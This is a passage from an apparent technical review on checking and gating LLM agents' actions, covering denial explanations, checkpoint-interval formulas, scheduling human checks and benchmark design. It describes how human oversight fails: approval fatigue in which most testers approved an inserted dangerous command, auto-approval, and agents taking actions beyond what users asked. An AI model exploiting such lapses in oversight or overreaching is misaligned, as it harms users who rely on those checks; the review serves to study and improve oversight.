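Sankar and colleagues also compared two kinds of denial. A bare denial contained only a notice that the software had not run the call, while an explained denial included the broken rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. Agents repeated the same call and were denied again after 30% of bare denials and 22% of explained ones. They later carried out 5.5% of denied actions properly after bare denials (34 of 620) and 9.1% after explained ones (48 of 526).

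These percentages are also lower than r because they count an agent as having recovered only if it met the missing requirement and then carried out the same action. They exclude agents that switched to a different tool or rightly gave up on a forbidden action.

Explanations had less effect on whether agents solved the whole task. Agents solved 72.7% of tasks without the gate, 68.9% with bare denials and 70.9% with explained ones. The 2-point difference between the two kinds of denial could be due to chance, and the extra recoveries can account for only a small part of it. Agents solved about 73% of tasks in which they recovered from a denial and 35% of those in which they were denied but didn't recover, so 14 more recoveries would lead to about five more solved tasks out of 1,390, or 0.4 percentage points.

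More specific checks may help most on hard problems. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, had GPT-4.1 divide each problem into subtasks and write checks for each, some in code and some in plain language. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, did the subtasks. If its result failed a check, it received an explanation or an error trace and could try again, up to three attempts in all. After that, GPT-4.1 read the record of what had happened and wrote a new plan.

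With written checks, replanning after a rejection raised accuracy from 31.1% to 40.5% on a set of hard programming problems and from 32.0% to 41.2% on olympiad mathematics. With a general-purpose verifier, replanning didn't improve accuracy on the programming problems and raised it by 5.4 percentage points on the mathematics. On three easier sets, replanning helped about as much with the general verifier as with the written checks. The written checks may also have caught more errors, so better explanations may not account for all of their advantage on the hard problems.

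An explanation that names the permitted options may be better still. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites an experiment in which such feedback raised one model's repaired tasks from 14 to 36 out of 50.

### When advice makes things worse

Gupta (2026) found in *AgentFaultBench* that advice can also stop an agent from recovering. The agents had to create an issue and a report in GitLab, a platform for software projects, while the test software injected tool errors. If an agent tried to finish with steps missing, it received either a list of those steps with advice or a neutral invitation to take one more turn. Compared with the neutral message, the advice lowered the success rate by 8.3 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, left it unchanged for GPT-4.1 mini and raised it by 1.1 points for GPT-4.1.

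In 20 cases, GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral message but failed with the advice. Each time, GitLab had appeared to refuse a request because too many had arrived at once, and the agent only needed to wait one to five seconds. Instead, it reported the task as incomplete and called no further tools. It may have given up because the advice ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked, but Gupta could not isolate the cause.

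A later version of the advice, which also told the agent what the software had already done, raised the number of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed from 72 to 82 out of 96. GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model had already completed all the recoverable cases without it. These cases involved tool errors rather than a verifier's rejections, but a rejection that offers the agent a way to stop could have the same effect. A gate should probably suggest stopping only when it has confirmed that no permitted action remains.

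### Going back

A good explanation of a rejection doesn't help if the agent's earlier actions have ruled out the alternative. Suppose the airline agent cancels the old ticket, and a gate then rejects the new booking because the customer's voucher doesn't cover it. The rejection is correct, but the customer now has no ticket. To avoid this, the verifier should check the cancellation and the booking together, before the agent does either.

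An agent can recover much more easily if it can return to an earlier state. Andrade and colleagues also tried their stricter verifier on a simulated robot arm that had to assemble a stand and hang a wrench on it. The feedback encouraged the robot to back up and try again, and success rose by 8 percentage points, or about a third. After a failed attempt, the robot can usually try to pick up the wrench again. Xu and colleagues' system starts again from the beginning after each new plan. This works for the same reason as *Sherlock*'s rollback, which is that the subtasks mostly produce text and code that the software can throw away. Neither study compared going back with continuing from the point of rejection, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from going back.

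Software can also roll back the conversation by deleting the rejected attempt. The tests by Sinha and colleagues suggested this might help, since models make more errors after reading their own mistakes. Woo and colleagues found a serious drawback when they varied how software reported a failed tool call to 13 open models. When the software removed the failed call and left only a note about it, Llama models often failed to stop after errors they couldn't fix. Keeping the failed call and adding the note as a new user message avoided this problem.

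On one benchmark of tool failures, that format raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark and wasn't the best format for every model. A team that wants to delete rejected attempts should test doing so on its own agent first.

### Stronger models

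Newer models correct more of their errors without help. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents doing desktop and web tasks. The agents corrected 54.8% of the desktop errors and 32.8% of the web errors, typically within two or three steps. On desktop tasks where all three models they compared made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 43.8% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, corrected 64.4%.

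An agent that corrects itself is probably also good at using a rejection, but it needs the rejection less often. If Sonnet 4.5 corrected 80% of its errors with a verifier's help, the verifier would add only about 16 percentage points, because the model corrects 64% without it. To measure what a verifier adds, a team has to compare the share of errors the agent corrects with and without it.

Correcting only some of the errors may not be enough. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they corrected every error, 18.0% when they corrected some, and 20.6% when they corrected none. Part of this difference probably arises because agents are more likely both to correct their errors and to complete the task when the task is easier. But the figures are consistent with the earlier point that a task still fails if the agent fixes only one of two fatal mistakes.

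Even current models recover poorly from a rejection when the task is too hard for them. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), agents submitted a plan and could revise it up to twice if it was rejected, often with feedback on which part had failed. Revision lowered the models' average losses (lower is better) from a range of 0.60 to 0.98 to a range of 0.42 to 0.62. Three of the four models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol) reduced their loss to 0.13 or less on the easy and medium tasks. On one of the hardest sets, all four models still had losses of 0.77 to 0.82 after revision. Rejections helped when a model had missed a fact about the situation, but did little when it couldn't solve the planning problem even with the facts.

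## How often to check

An agent that has to go back after a rejection loses less work if the last check was recent. But every check takes time, so if the agent can redo its steps, there is a best interval between checks.

### The simplest rule

Suppose a verifier checks the agent's work every m steps, and each check takes as long as c steps. An error can happen anywhere in the interval, so on average it forces the agent to redo half of it. The time lost per step is then:

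c/m + ε·m/2

Longer intervals shrink the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative, −c/m² + ε/2, to zero gives the best interval:

m = √(2c/ε)

With c = 2 and ε = 0.01, the verifier should check every 20 steps. With ε = 0.04, it should check every 10, so an agent that makes four times as many errors needs only twice as many checks. The interval doesn't have to be exact, because one that is twice or half the best length increases the lost time by only a quarter.

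The rule comes from computing, where Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) calculated how often a long-running program should save its state so that it can restart from there after a failure. On a machine where a job failed about every 14.7 hours and saving took 15 seconds, the optimum interval was 21 minutes. Engineers still use the formula. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies it to training a language model on 504 graphics processors. In one phase, the interval was 1.4 times the optimum, and saving and failures together took 1.82% of the time, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.72%.

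Young assumed that someone notices a failure at once, but an agent's error can stay hidden until the next check, after the agent has finished the interval. The agent can redo only half the interval, on average, if the verifier identifies the first wrong step. If the verifier rejects the interval as a whole, the agent must redo all of it, and the best interval shrinks to about √(c/ε), or 14 steps instead of 20.

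Zhao and colleagues derived this version of the formula and tested it on GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps and got 4.9% of steps wrong, so without checks it finished only 51 of 100 chains correctly. The researchers then had a program check the work and counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. The formula predicted that checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, would use the fewest calls in total, and the measurements matched the prediction. The test conditions favoured the formula, because the steps were all of one kind and the program was always right.

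A verifier that sometimes misses errors should check more often. If it catches an error with probability d at each check, the error goes undetected for 1/d − 1 further intervals on average, and the best interval becomes √(c / (ε·(1/d − 1/2))). With d = 0.5, the best interval is about 12 steps instead of 20. This assumes that a second check is as likely to catch the error as the first, which is optimistic if the verifier can't recognise that kind of error.

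A check may take longer when it covers more steps. If checking m steps takes time a + b·m, the verifier spends b on each step regardless of the interval between checks, so only the fixed part a belongs in the formula. For a person, a is mostly the time lost to the interruption. For a program that reads a log line by line, a may be close to zero, so the program might as well check after every step.

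### Confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing

Young warned that his interval is just a design goal if a program can save its state only between steps of different lengths. *On the Optimum Checkpoint Selection Problem* (Toueg and Babaoğlu, 1983) solved that problem with an algorithm that picks the best boundaries between steps for saving. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to decide when an agent should ask a person to check its work.

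They first watched eight people supervise three commercial agents. Each person did five tasks: planning a trip, filling a grocery cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and cooking in the video game Overcooked. Most of the time, the participants could check only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this. They usually went through the same stages:

1. **Confirm.** The user compares the result with what she wanted.
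2. **Diagnose.** If something is wrong, she goes back and inspects the steps in order until she finds the first bad one.
3. **Correct.** She tells the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

The model turns these stages into an expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check after step j. Then:

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) · V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) · [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

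The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. If the error is at step m, the user diagnoses steps i + 1 to m, and the agent redoes steps m to j. V(i) is the expected remaining time from step i if the user makes the next check at the best point, so it is the smallest T(i, j) over all j. After an error at step m, the expected remaining time is V(m − 1), because the steps before m are now confirmed but the repeated steps can go wrong again.

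A computer can solve this by *dynamic programming*. It starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards, reusing the values of V it has already found.

### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the agent gets the five steps right with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. They leave out the time for corrections because every error needs one correction, wherever the checks are.

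Before step 5, the only option is to check at the end. That takes 1 unit. With probability 0.15 the step is wrong, which adds 1 for diagnosis and 1 for redoing it, and then the user is back where she was. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 · (2 + V(4)), which gives 1.53. Working backwards gives the other values, with the best option in each row in bold:

| Confirmed so far | Next check after step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
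|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |
| Step 1 | – | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| Steps 1–2 | – | – | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
| Steps 1–3 | – | – | – | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| Steps 1–4 | – | – | – | – | **1.53** |

If all goes well, the user checks after step 2 and again after step 5. The second row applies only if the first check finds step 2 wrong, which leaves only step 1 confirmed. Her next check then comes after step 3. (The paper lists the next checks from starting points 1, 2 and 3 as 2, 3 and 5, which matches the table if a starting point is the next step to run.) The expected time is 7.51 units, compared with 8.96 for checking every step and 9.68 for checking only at the end.

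The first check comes early because the first two steps are unreliable. There is a 51% chance that at least one of them is wrong, compared with 35% for the last three. A check takes the same time wherever it is placed, so it is best used once enough risk has built up. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, four steps in the middle of a 16-step task had 75% accuracy and the others were more reliable. The algorithm placed checks closer together around those four steps.

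In another simulation, all 16 steps were equally reliable. The algorithm placed a check after nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or less, and only at the end when it was 99%. The simple rule gives a similar answer at 99%. A confirmation took as long as a step, so the best interval is √(2 · 1/0.01), or about 14 steps.

### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the scheduled checks with a single check at the end. The agent was simulated, so its speed and errors were the same for everyone. Each of the 48 participants supervised it both ways in three domains: shopping (8 steps, modeled at 87.5% accuracy per step), image editing (12 steps, 91%) and Overcooked (16 steps, 93%).

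Average completion time fell 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. The reduction was 17.44% for shopping, 7.46% for image editing and 15.64% for Overcooked. Users spent more time confirming but less time diagnosing, and the agent had less to redo. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker because users had fewer steps to review. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred a single check at the end.

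Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Checking only at the end wastes the most time after an early error, because the agent has to redo nearly everything.

The compared trials always contained an error, which probably makes the saving look larger than it would be in practice. At the assumed accuracies, about a third of runs would have no error, and intermediate checks would only slow those down. Many of today's agents are also more reliable than the simulated one, and under the model, a single check is best for tasks this short once accuracy is high enough.

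The experiment also can't show that the exact positions of the checks matter, because it didn't test evenly spaced checks. In simulations of the same three domains, the algorithm's schedule was only slightly faster than placing about the right number of checks at random. We would expect this when all the steps are equally reliable. Careful placement should matter more when some steps are much riskier than others.

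### Errors that users didn't identify

In the model, users always notice an error and find the first wrong step. In the first study, users failed to identify an error that was there in 5 of the 40 trials.

In two of these trials, the agent chose a hotel that was slightly too expensive but had better transport connections, and the participants couldn't say whether this was wrong. As with the two credit cards, having the agent ask first would probably have helped more than checking more often.

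The other three were in Overcooked. The participants saw that the result was wrong and looked back for the cause, but they passed over the first error because the agent had carried on and they expected it to correct itself. That is reasonable if the agent often does, but it makes diagnosis less reliable. If the user marks a later step as the first error, the agent restarts from a state that is already wrong. A check soon after the error would leave fewer later steps to confuse the user, though she might still wait to see whether the agent corrects itself.

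Five trials are too few to estimate how often people miss errors, but they suggest that the model works best for tasks with a clear right answer, which Zhou and colleagues list among its assumptions.

### Deciding during the run

A schedule made in advance can't take account of what the agent learns on the way. Wang and colleagues, who used the example of the sixty-day-old shipping address, instead decide before each state-changing action whether another check is worthwhile. The agent could stop checking now and either act or decline, whichever has the lower expected loss. If that loss is S, then:

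value of a check = S now − average S after the result − cost of the check

The agent runs the check with the highest value, updates its estimates, and repeats this until no check has a positive value.

As in the earlier example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is wrong and declining to ship means a loss of 10. If a lost parcel means a loss of 50, shipping now has an expected loss of 5, so S is 5. The agent has two possible checks:

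- Looking at recent orders costs 1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the orders confirm the address (82% of cases), the agent ships with an expected loss of 0.61. If they contradict it, the chance of an error rises to 50% and the agent declines. S averages 2.30 afterwards, so the check is worth 5 − 2.30 − 1 = 1.70.
- Asking the customer costs 3 and always settles the matter. The agent then declines in one case in ten, so S averages 1.00, and the check is worth 5 − 1 − 3 = 1.00.

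The agent therefore looks at the orders first. If they confirm the address, asking the customer could save at most another 0.49, so the agent ships. If they contradict it, asking is worth 10 − 5 − 3 = 2, so the agent asks. The total loss, including the checks, averages 2.94, compared with 4.00 if the agent always asked the customer.

Wang and colleagues kept the action and the evidence the same and changed only the size of the possible loss. Their system checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases.

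An agent that looks only one check ahead can stop checking too soon, because sometimes two checks together would change the decision when neither would alone. In one test, an agent using this one-step rule let through only 17.0% of the safe actions and declined the rest without checking. When it could also consider pairs of checks, it let through all the safe actions.

On ToolSandbox, a benchmark with simulated tools, the full system spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. Both carried out every safe action and no harmful ones. But two thirds of the proposed actions were harmful, a far higher share than most agents would propose. On AppWorld, a simulated set of apps where 19% of proposed actions were harmful, a simpler version of the system cut harmful actions to 7.9% of cases and spent 21.3% less than the fixed policy. However, the agent completed 28.0%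 of tasks, compared with 35.5% without any checks.

The rule requires estimates of the error probability, the loss and the verifier's reliability, which a team may not have. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a less demanding approach. A reviewing model decides separately whether the agent must go back and how soon to review the agent's work again, so it can let a doubtful step pass and check again soon. The agent can also request a review, but scheduled reviews are still necessary because the agent may not detect that it has stopped making progress.

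### Whether people still read what they approve

All these rules treat every check as equally effective, no matter how many came before it. But people who must approve many actions in a row may stop reading what they approve, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

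We can put these figures into the expected-gain formula with the earlier values ε = 0.10, r = 0.6 and L = 100. At d = 0.17, a check saves 1.02 on average, barely more than a cost of 1. At d = 0.05, it saves only 0.30.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was introducing an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic did not report how many safe commands that reviewer would block. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own code. But even early in a session they missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

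Many approval requests also lack the information a person needs to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and poor user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user can't see what the script does.

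People seem to check plans more closely than single actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of plans. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, since a plan also gives them more to disagree with. But it fits the idea that an agent should ask less often, and about things a person can judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approval of whole plans among several ways to reduce requests. Another is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment. Anthropic says this cut requests by 84%, but its safety depends on the sandbox's settings.

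Fewer approval requests don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action separately. Another first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

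The rules reduced requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions that group blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause much fatigue, and the two designs differed in more than the number of requests, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. But it shows that people can approve unwanted actions even when they see relatively few requests.

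Careless approvals can also make checks too infrequent if the schedule is based on them. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the estimate of each step's reliability as the user confirms or corrects the agent's work. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure rather than growing trust. Suppose the estimate starts at 9 successes in 10, and the user then approves 90 steps without reading them. The estimate rises to 99 in 100. If a check takes as long as one step, the simple rule then lengthens the interval between checks from 4 or 5 steps to 14, although the agent is no more reliable.

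## Testing with benchmarks of graded difficulty

Most benchmarks can't show which property of a task makes checking worthwhile, because longer tasks usually also involve more tools, more ambiguous choices and more changes to records. An experimenter needs sets of tasks that differ in only one property.

### Changing one property at a time

Suppose an agent has to fill in an order form with 24 lines. For each line, it looks up a product's price in a catalogue, adds the price to another figure, and enters the sum. A program generates the forms, so it knows the right entry for every line. The experimenter can change four properties:

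- **Number of steps.** The form can have 12, 24 or 48 lines.
- **Dependency.** In the *separate* version, the form itself gives the figure to add. In the *chained* version, the agent adds the price to its own entry on the line above, so one wrong entry makes all the later ones wrong too.
- **Decision points.** On some lines, two products in the catalogue fit the description, and a rule at the top of the form determines which one to use.
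- **Irreversible actions.** Some lines lock as soon as the agent fills them in, while it can correct the others until the end.

The separate and chained versions both take one lookup and one addition per line, but the chained version might still be harder, for example because the agent has to find its last entry in a long conversation. To test this, the experimenter can give the agent forms that are correct up to some line and ask only for the next entry. If the agent still makes more errors on the chained forms, the versions differ in more than dependency.

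If a form counts as a success only when every line is right, chaining has no effect on the success rate, because a single error makes the form fail in both versions. The difference appears only if the experimenter also counts the wrong lines.

Prerequisites alone do not create this kind of dependency. In Zhang and colleagues' equipment-buying plans, a prerequisite determines when the agent may carry out a step, but no step uses a figure that an earlier step produced. Errors therefore hardly spread, which may be another reason denser prerequisites had no consistent effect.

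### Generating the tasks

The generator that Zhang and colleagues built still has most of the features such a test needs. It starts from a *seed*, a number that fixes all the random choices. It draws the steps of a plan from 18 templates, links them at a chosen density, and writes the user's messages. The same seed produces the same episode, so every version of the agent can be tested on the same tasks, and new seeds produce tasks that no model has seen in training. Every conversation has 44 turns, so a larger plan doesn't give the agent more messages to read. An optional setting adds requests that could refer to either of two steps.

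The researchers also tested the scoring with a script that always gave the right response. It got a perfect score in all 200 trials, but failed all 15 trials when they put it behind a deliberately corrupted gate.

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) hide the dependency graph from the agent. The agent moves one cell at a time across a map it can only partly see. Some cells contain tasks, and the agent learns what a task requires only when it reaches that cell. A task may need all of its prerequisites or just one of them. The tasks have symbols instead of names, so a model can't use what it already knows about, say, the order of steps in a recipe. The experimenter sets the number of tasks, how many can sit at each depth of the graph, and how densely they fill the map.

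Park and colleagues can count wrong moves without assuming a single best route:

1. At each move, they list the useful destinations, which are the unvisited cells next to explored ones and any task that is ready to complete. Once the final task is ready, it is the only useful destination.
2. A move that brings the agent no closer to any useful destination is an error.
3. If there are several useful destinations, an agent could wander between them forever and always be getting closer to one. So a move also counts as an error if it closes a loop or repeats the same stretch a third time without any progress in between.

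The tests covered 13 models but no verifiers. A wrong move on these maps only wastes time, so studying irreversible actions would require adding something like doors that lock behind the agent.

Chaining simple subtasks, as Xie and colleagues did in AgentSynth, gives less control but works with real software. A model proposes a small task, an agent carries it out, and a model proposes a follow-up. Another model then summarises the first one to six subtasks as a single request. An agent has already completed each part, so the whole request should be possible, and human reviewers judged 91% of a sample to be feasible and realistic. However, the average number of applications rises from 1.2 at level 1 (one subtask) to 3.3 at level 6 (six subtasks), and the number of steps over which the agent has to remember something rises from 2 to 18. If a verifier helped more at level 6, the reason could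 be the extra subtasks, the extra applications or the longer span to remember. Comparing only tasks with the same number of applications would rule out the second.

Even an artificial game may not let the experimenter vary each kind of difficulty separately. In a number-guessing game in *LatentGym* (2026), the experimenter can set the range of possible numbers and the size of a hidden set that governs every round. A third kind of difficulty, how much knowing the hidden set helps in later rounds, depends on those two settings, so the experimenter can't change it without changing at least one of them.

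*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tests ambiguous choices by varying the number of wrong items that a web agent could plausibly mistake for its target. All six agents found the target less often as this number grew. With three such items, the two strongest agents kept about 90% of their one-item success rate, while the other four lost 26% to 49% of theirs. Adding the same number of wrong items therefore raises the error rate ε by different amounts for different agents, so a benchmark's difficulty labels can't replace a pilot with the agent under test.

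A step limit can also distort the comparison, because an agent may fail a long task just by running out of steps. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) uses three layouts of increasing difficulty, with the same field of view and possible moves in each. It allows 400 steps, roughly one per grid cell, so that the limit rarely determines the result.

### Published gains at different levels

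Few studies report the gain from verification separately for different kinds of task, but *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) does. At each step of a simulated household task, an agent proposes 16 actions and a small verifier picks one. The paper tests this method on EB-ALFRED, which sorts its tasks into six groups of 50 by the skill they require. The table shows how many percentage points the trained verifier added to each agent's success rate.

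| Agent | Basic | Common sense | Complex instructions | Long tasks | Spatial | Visual appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, fine-tuned | +5 | +6 | +4 | +12 | +9 | −7 |
| Gemma 4B, fine-tuned | +5 | +6 | +11 | −3 | +3 | −3 |
| Qwen 72B | +17 | +1 | +10 | +3 | −2 | +15 |
| Gemma 27B | +6 | +5 | +1 | +2 | −1 | +7 |
| InternVL 38B | +6 | +10 | +13 | +17 | +8 | +11 |

Verification helped most on long tasks for Qwen 3B and InternVL, but not for the other three agents. Each group has only 50 tasks, so a gain of 12 points is six tasks, and chance could explain much of the variation. The groups also differ in ways other than length, so even a consistent pattern would be hard to attribute to length.

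The average gains Singhi and colleagues report are better evidence because their study had two controls. When an untrained model of the same size chose among the candidate actions, success on EB-ALFRED stayed at 44%, compared with 49% for the trained verifier, so proposing more actions wasn't enough. They also gave the agent the same number of model calls as the version with the verifier (96 per step) and took a majority vote among its proposals, which helped, but less than the verifier did.

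### The arms of the experiment

An *arm* is one version of the agent's set-up. Comparing only two arms, one with checks and one without, leaves several possible explanations for a gain. Each of the other arms below can rule out one of them.

| Arm | What happens | What the comparison can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No check | The agent works alone | – |
| End check | The verifier judges only the finished task, and the agent can try again after a rejection | One late check would do as well |
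| Every step | The verifier judges every step | Checking only some steps gives up much of the gain |
| Targeted steps | The verifier judges only certain steps, such as decision points | – |
| Random steps | The verifier judges the same number of steps, chosen at random | It doesn't matter which steps the verifier checks |
| Empty requests | The agent gets requests to revise that have nothing to do with whether the step was right | Any request to think again would help |
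| Extra attempts | The verifier's share of the computing goes to more attempts by the agent | More computing alone would help as much |
| Oracle verifier | A program that knows the right answer does the checking | The verifier's own mistakes explain a small gain |

The empty requests must be as frequent as the real rejections and use the same words. One way to do this is to apply the verifier's verdicts from one task to the same step numbers in another. The agent then gets about as many rejections in about the same places, but the detection rate d equals the false-alarm rate f. This works only if the verifier's messages don't mention the details of a step.

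The extra attempts can be whole attempts or extra proposals for a single step, as in Singhi and colleagues' vote. The experimenter must also choose among them without the answer key. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded would give this arm an unfair advantage, because it would in effect use the answer key to pick the successful attempt.

Checking the same number of random steps as decision points may not take the same amount of computing, since decision points can take longer to judge. Recording tokens as well as checks would show any difference.

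### Gains in success and cuts in the error rate

As tasks get longer, the gain from checking rises and then falls, even if the verifier works equally well at every length. A larger gain on 200-step tasks than on 10-step tasks is therefore no evidence that the verifier is better at long tasks. To test that, the experimenter has to estimate how much the verifier reduces the error rate at each length.

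If errors are independent and any one of them makes the task fail, then an agent with success rate s makes about −ln(s) errors per attempt on average. So:

share of errors left = ln(success with checks) / ln(success without checks)

This table applies the formula to three lengths from the earlier example of long chains, where the checks removed 80% of errors:

| Steps | Success without checks | Success with checks | Gain in percentage points | Share of errors left |
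|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% | 8 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 13% | 67% | 54 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 37% | 36 | 0.2 |

We can also use the formula to compare the effect of other properties. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the user's requests, the success rate was 50% with only the transcript and 78% with enforcement, which by the formula leaves 36% of the errors. After they added ambiguous requests, the rates fell to 31% and 50%, which leaves 59%. Enforcement removed a smaller share of the errors when there was ambiguity, as we would expect from a gate that allows either step. But each success rate comes from 64 episodes, so the difference could be due to chance.

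The formula is misleading if some tasks are much harder than others. In the earlier example mixing easy and hard tasks, checks that removed 80% of errors raised success from 50% to 69%, but the formula would put the reduction at only 46%. Counting wrong steps directly as well is safer, and a generator makes this possible because it supplies the right answers.

Even then, the count has to accept every good step. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a study of how to present a task's state to an agent, compared the agent's actions with an expected action. Several steps could be ready at once, and 65 actions that differed from the expected one were all legal and moved the task forward. A measure that allowed only one order would have counted them as errors.

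When counting errors, the evaluator should also judge each step by the situation the agent is in. On a chained form, a line counts as a new error only if the agent picked the wrong product or added incorrectly to its previous entry. Otherwise, one mistake on line 3 would count as 22 errors.

Repair rates are harder to compare between arms. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* warns that an agent that makes fewer mistakes may be left with the harder ones. If a safeguard prevents the easy errors, the repair rate r among the remaining errors can fall even though the agent is no worse at repairing any given error.

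### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

A verifier can't raise a success rate that is already close to 100% (a *ceiling effect*). In another household benchmark, Singhi and colleagues' agent completed 97% of the tasks involving unfamiliar objects, with or without the verifier. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal on all of Park and colleagues' maps. A verifier could still reduce wasted moves on those maps, but this wouldn't change the success rate.

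The opposite problem is the *floor effect*, where almost every attempt fails with or without checks. In Singhi and colleagues' tests, Gemma 27B completed none of the long household tasks alone and 2% with the verifier. On AgentSynth, the first agents Xie and colleagues tested completed 18% of tasks at level 1 and 4% at level 6, which left little room to measure a further decline. The agent based on GPT-5.1, which fell from 62% to 14%, is much better suited to such a comparison.

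If checks remove the same share of errors however many steps a task has, they add the most percentage points to the success rate when the agent alone succeeds on between 13% of tasks (for a verifier that removes 80% of errors) and 37% (for one that removes very few). An experimenter can run a short pilot without checks and adjust the number of steps until success falls in that range. The pilot has to be repeated for each new model.

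### How many runs it takes

Suppose the success rate is p₁ without checks and p₂ with them, and every run is independent. The number of runs needed in each arm is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With the factor 7.85, a test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 75% to 80% takes about 1,090 runs per arm. Detecting the best result in *SWE-VERIFIER*, a rise from 75.47% to 77.20%, would take about 9,500 runs per arm.

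The number of runs needed grows with the square of the precision, so small studies can detect only large effects. With the 128 episodes per arm that Zhang and colleagues used, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 17 percentage points or more when success is near 50%. That was enough to detect the effect of enforcement on Qwen3-235B, but it wouldn't be enough for most of the gains in the household tests.

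To show that a property of the task matters, an experiment has to compare two gains, such as the gain on chained forms and the gain on separate ones. Each gain has its own random error, so detecting a difference between them takes twice as many runs per cell (one arm on one kind of task) as detecting a single gain of the same size, and there are four cells instead of two. If detecting a 5-point gain takes about 2,200 runs in total, detecting a 5-point difference between two gains takes about 8,700.

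Running the same tasks in both arms can greatly reduce these numbers. Only the tasks with different results then count. If checks rescue a share b of the tasks and spoil a share c, the number of tasks needed is:

n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

With b = 8% and c = 3%, the gain is still 5 points, but about 340 tasks are enough instead of 1,090. If the two results on each task were unrelated, the two arms would differ on around 35% of tasks, and the formula would give 1,090 again.

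McNemar's test, which Zhang and colleagues used, is based on this principle. For example, in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, giving an 8-billion-parameter model a more compact view of the task raised the share of steps that matched the expected action from 36.3% to 83.8%. Success rose only from 1 run in 20 to 7 in 20 (p = 0.07), which is consistent with seven runs that succeeded only with the compact view and one that succeeded only without it. In a second setting, the share of matching steps also doubled, but success rose only from 1 run to 3. Twenty runs were far too few to measure the effect on completed tasks, though they were plenty for measuring single steps.

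Running the same tasks in both arms helps most when some tasks are much easier than others, because the easy ones then succeed in both and the hard ones fail in both. A generator that holds difficulty constant removes much of this advantage, but the experimenter can get it back by letting the arms share part of each run. A checked run is the same as an unchecked one until the verifier raises its first flag, so the software can save the unchecked run and branch off at the flag. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they resampled single trap turns to study repeated bookings. Sharing runs is valid only if the agent never sees the verifier's approvals and the software can restore the environment exactly.

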